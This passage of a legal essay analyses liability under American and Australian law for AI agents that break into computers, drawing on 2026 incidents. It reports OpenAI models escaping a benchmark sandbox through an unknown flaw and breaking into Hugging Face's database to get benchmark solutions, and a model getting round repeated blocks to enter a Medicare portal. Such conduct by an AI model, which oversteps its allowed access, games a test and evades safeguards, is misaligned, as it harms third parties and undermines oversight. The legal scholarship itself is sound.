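The same problem arose under the criminal law in 2026, with agents built by OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its researchers had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. The researchers had made the models less likely to refuse and had left some of the usual safeguards off. The models could install software packages through an internal service but were supposed to have no other route to the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the benchmark's solutions, and broke into its production database to get them.

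OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and said they had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, similarly thought the agent had been fairly cautious and had not been trying to break things. A lack of malice would be a weak defence for a person. A student who breaks into a professor's office to copy the exam answers may wish the professor well, but he still intends to enter the office. Entering the database was the models' means of getting the solutions, so if they had intentions at all, they directly intended to enter it, and a prosecutor would not need to rely on oblique intent.

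The other break-in happened in June, before the one at Hugging Face became public. It began while an internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the model was repeatedly blocked, tried other ways to get the information, and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. The government did not believe that the model had reached anyone's personal information.

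Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the agent had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering billions of runs, but did not notify the Australian government until September 10. It sent the notice to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public.

With a human researcher, the blocks would be strong evidence of knowledge, because someone who gets round several refusals can hardly say he thought he had permission. The inference is weaker for the model, because a policy trained to persist after errors might respond to a refusal as it would to a broken link. An examiner could test this by replaying the run with each kind of obstacle and comparing what the model did. The people at OpenAI were also in different positions in the two tasks, since the ExploitGym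 researchers knew they were running models set up to hack, while whoever gave the Medicare model its task had asked for desk research.

### Intentional access

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has several offences with different mental elements. The table lists those most relevant to an intrusion by an agent.

| Offence | What the defendant must do, and with what state of mind | State of mind about damage |
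|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access | None; no damage is needed |
| Damage by transmission | Knowingly send a program, code or command | Intention to cause damage without authorisation |
| Reckless damage | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness |
| Damage and loss | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None |

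Recklessness appears only in the third row, and only for damage that follows intentional unauthorised access. The Act has no offence of recklessly deploying an agent. If a company carelessly runs an agent that enters a stranger's database, nobody commits any of these offences unless a person intended the access or the damage.

The researcher who started the ExploitGym run intended the models to attack machines inside the test but, according to OpenAI, did not plan for them to attack Hugging Face. In 1986 Congress changed the state of mind required for access offences from "knowingly" to "intentionally" to spare people who accessed someone else's files by mistake. A person whose software makes that mistake is even further from the kind of defendant Congress meant to punish.

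A prosecutor could charge the company instead. American federal law generally attributes the knowledge and intentions of employees acting on a company's behalf to the company, so at least one employee normally has to have the required intention. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), however, an appeal court allowed jurors to combine what different employees knew. One OpenAI employee may have known how well the models could hack, another that the safeguards were off, and a third that the package service had a connection to the outside. But the flaw in that service was previously unknown, so their combined knowledge would amount only to awareness of a risk. Combining their knowledge also would not create an intention that none of them had.

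In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He meant it to spread unnoticed, but it copied itself far faster than he had expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris was prosecuted under the Act and argued that he had not intended any damage. In 1991 a federal appeal court upheld his conviction because the Act then required intention only for the access, not for the damage. The code was good evidence of that intention, since he had designed the worm to enter other people's computers. If he had instead trained a program to gather information and it had learned to spread, the prosecution would not have had that evidence.

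Under oblique intent, a company that knew its agents were virtually certain to break into somebody's system would intend the break-in. That would fill the gap only if the word "intentionally" in the Act covers such knowledge. The Act does not define the word, but the Senate committee responsible for the 1986 change wrote that the conduct or result must have been the person's "conscious objective". Those are the *Model Penal Code*'s words for purpose, and they exclude a side effect that someone merely foresees. The committee's report is not part of the statute, so a court could read the word more broadly. The prosecutor would still have to show near-certainty about a particular run, or persuade the court to accept statistical knowledge of what a large number of runs will do.

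A company's position gets worse over time. Before the first break-in, OpenAI could say it had foreseen only a remote risk. But a company that has read reports of agents evading blocks, and keeps running the same agents with the same access, knows more each month. The *Quoine* majority was willing to count what a programmer learns after writing the code, which would matter here, although an American criminal court does not have to follow it.

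Australian law is more favourable to a prosecutor on this point. Under the Commonwealth Criminal Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, which is a form of oblique intent. But the basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data also requires the person to *know* that the access is unauthorised. An employee who does not know that the agent is going to enter the portal does not meet either requirement. Unusually, the Code also lets a court attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. To use this provision, a prosecutor would need evidence of how OpenAI treated earlier signs that its agents got round restrictions, and that evidence would matter much more than what the Medicare model predicted.

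### Inquiries and new offences

Albanese set up a taskforce in September and asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. On November 10 he accepted all the recommendations of the taskforce's review. It was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government plans a regulator that could impose financial penalties, and standards that would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour quickly. OpenAI has apologised for the breach and for its slow response. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the models did in the Hugging Face incident.

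The Australian review also recommended options for a "failure to prevent" offence, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) explains. Existing offences of this type make a company guilty if someone acting for it commits a crime such as bribery, unless the company had taken proper steps to stop it. Prosecutors must show that someone committed bribery with the intention it requires, but not that any director knew about it. An AI agent cannot commit the underlying crime, so an offence copied from the bribery laws would never apply to it. Parliament would have to define what the company must prevent in terms of the agent's actions, such as entering a restricted system without permission.

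The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, could improve the evidence by making companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. The Office of Rep. Lieu says they would also have to preserve forensic records, including a model's weights. An examiner would need those weights to replay a run from just before the harmful act, because a later version of the model may behave differently. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model from the Hugging Face incident, which leaves open the possibility of testing it. The records required by the bill would help most in proving what the company knew, since having to report an incident would itself put the company on notice.

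### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI systems do not have intentions as humans do, and that people could escape liability by using such a system wherever the law requires intention. They propose judging the systems by objective standards instead of searching for their intentions. A court could require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that a system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies that design and use the system would be responsible for meeting the standard.

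Ayres and Balkin use defamation to show why this need not be unfair. An American politician who sues a newspaper must prove that it knew a story was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. The rule protects people's freedom to discuss public affairs without fear of being sued over an honest error. A chatbot has no such freedom, so Ayres and Balkin compare its false statements to injuries from a badly designed product.

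This works well for the Hugging Face break-in, at least in a claim for compensation. A court would ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care to contain models whose hacking ability it was testing, so nobody would have to establish what the models foresaw. The court could consider the missing safeguards, the connection through the package service and how long the models ran before anyone noticed.

The presumption about foreseeable consequences is harder to defend in criminal law. It closely resembles the rule in *DPP v Smith*, which Parliament reversed because it allowed a jury to find that a man intended a death he might not have foreseen. Ayres and Balkin can answer that no machine goes to prison as a result, but a person might if a court presumes intention from the agent's conduct and then attributes that intention to whoever used the agent.

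Objective standards also fit badly with fraud, Ashton's example of a wrong that consists partly of an intention. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. They honestly believed that the official consent they still needed was a formality, but the authorities then refused it. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed deceit, because carelessness alone does not make a statement dishonest. A legislature can create liability for careless statements, and many legal systems have it, but this is a different wrong from fraud and usually less serious.

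In *spoofing*, a trader places large orders that he means to cancel, so that other people think demand is changing and the price moves. The outward conduct is innocent, and American law defines the offence as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so a limit on cancellations would catch many of them. A standard of reasonable care would have to specify what a careful trader avoids doing, and the obvious answer, placing orders to mislead, still depends on intent.

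Prosecutors can use the design of a program that someone wrote to prove intent. Michael Coscia made about $1.4 million in 2011 with software that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. On one exchange, about 36 per cent of his small orders were filled, compared with fewer than 0.1 per cent of the large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as decoys, and a jury convicted him of spoofing. A policy trained only to make money could learn the same pattern without anybody asking for decoys. In that case, the behavioural test by Ward and colleagues might be useful. If the policy stops placing large orders when the price is going to move anyway, it was probably placing them to move the price. A court would still have to connect this evidence about the policy to a defendant.

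### Stand-ins for intent

*Operational Agency* proposes treating observable features of an AI system as stand-ins for the mental elements of an offence. Goal-directed behaviour stands in for intent, the system's predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the care that the law requires. A causal graph then links these features to the choices of developers, deployers and users, so that a court can divide responsibility among them. The proposal does not attribute guilt to the system, so it avoids much of the dispute over whether machines have minds.

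The proposal's stand-in for intent is easy to satisfy, because policies that trade honestly and policies that spoof a market are both goal-directed. A court needs to know which goal explains the large orders. The proposal relies partly on the training objective, but this doesn't identify the goal, because engineers also train honest trading programs to make money.

Tracing intent through a developer's choices has the opposite weakness. It gives good evidence about people, but the evidence often shows that they were careless. OpenAI chose to test the models on hacking, to reduce refusals and to leave safeguards off. From these choices a court might infer that OpenAI knowingly ran a risk, but not that anyone there wanted the models to enter Hugging Face's database. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access. If the court used the models' goal-directedness to fill that gap,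 it would be combining the models' apparent aim with OpenAI's carelessness to produce an intentional crime that neither had committed. Congress could avoid this by explicitly making it an offence to recklessly operate an agent that breaks into a computer.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's rule is narrower. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil claim by asserting that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument to a Canadian tribunal in 2024, after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, because the airline had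 not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

The California rule would have defeated the airline's argument without the court having to examine how the chatbot worked. It also stops a company from benefiting from having little control over its product. But the statute still lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A company that can no longer argue that its agent acted on its own may therefore be able to make much the same point by arguing that no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to find an unknown flaw and break into another company.

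A more serious limitation is that the rule removes a defence but does not help the claimant prove any element of the claim. The Air Canada customer needed to show only a lack of reasonable care. If he had sued for fraud, he would have had to show that someone at the airline knew the answer was false or did not care whether it was true. If the chatbot had learned to give that answer because it sold more tickets, and nobody at the airline had noticed, he would have lost the fraud claim even under the California rule.
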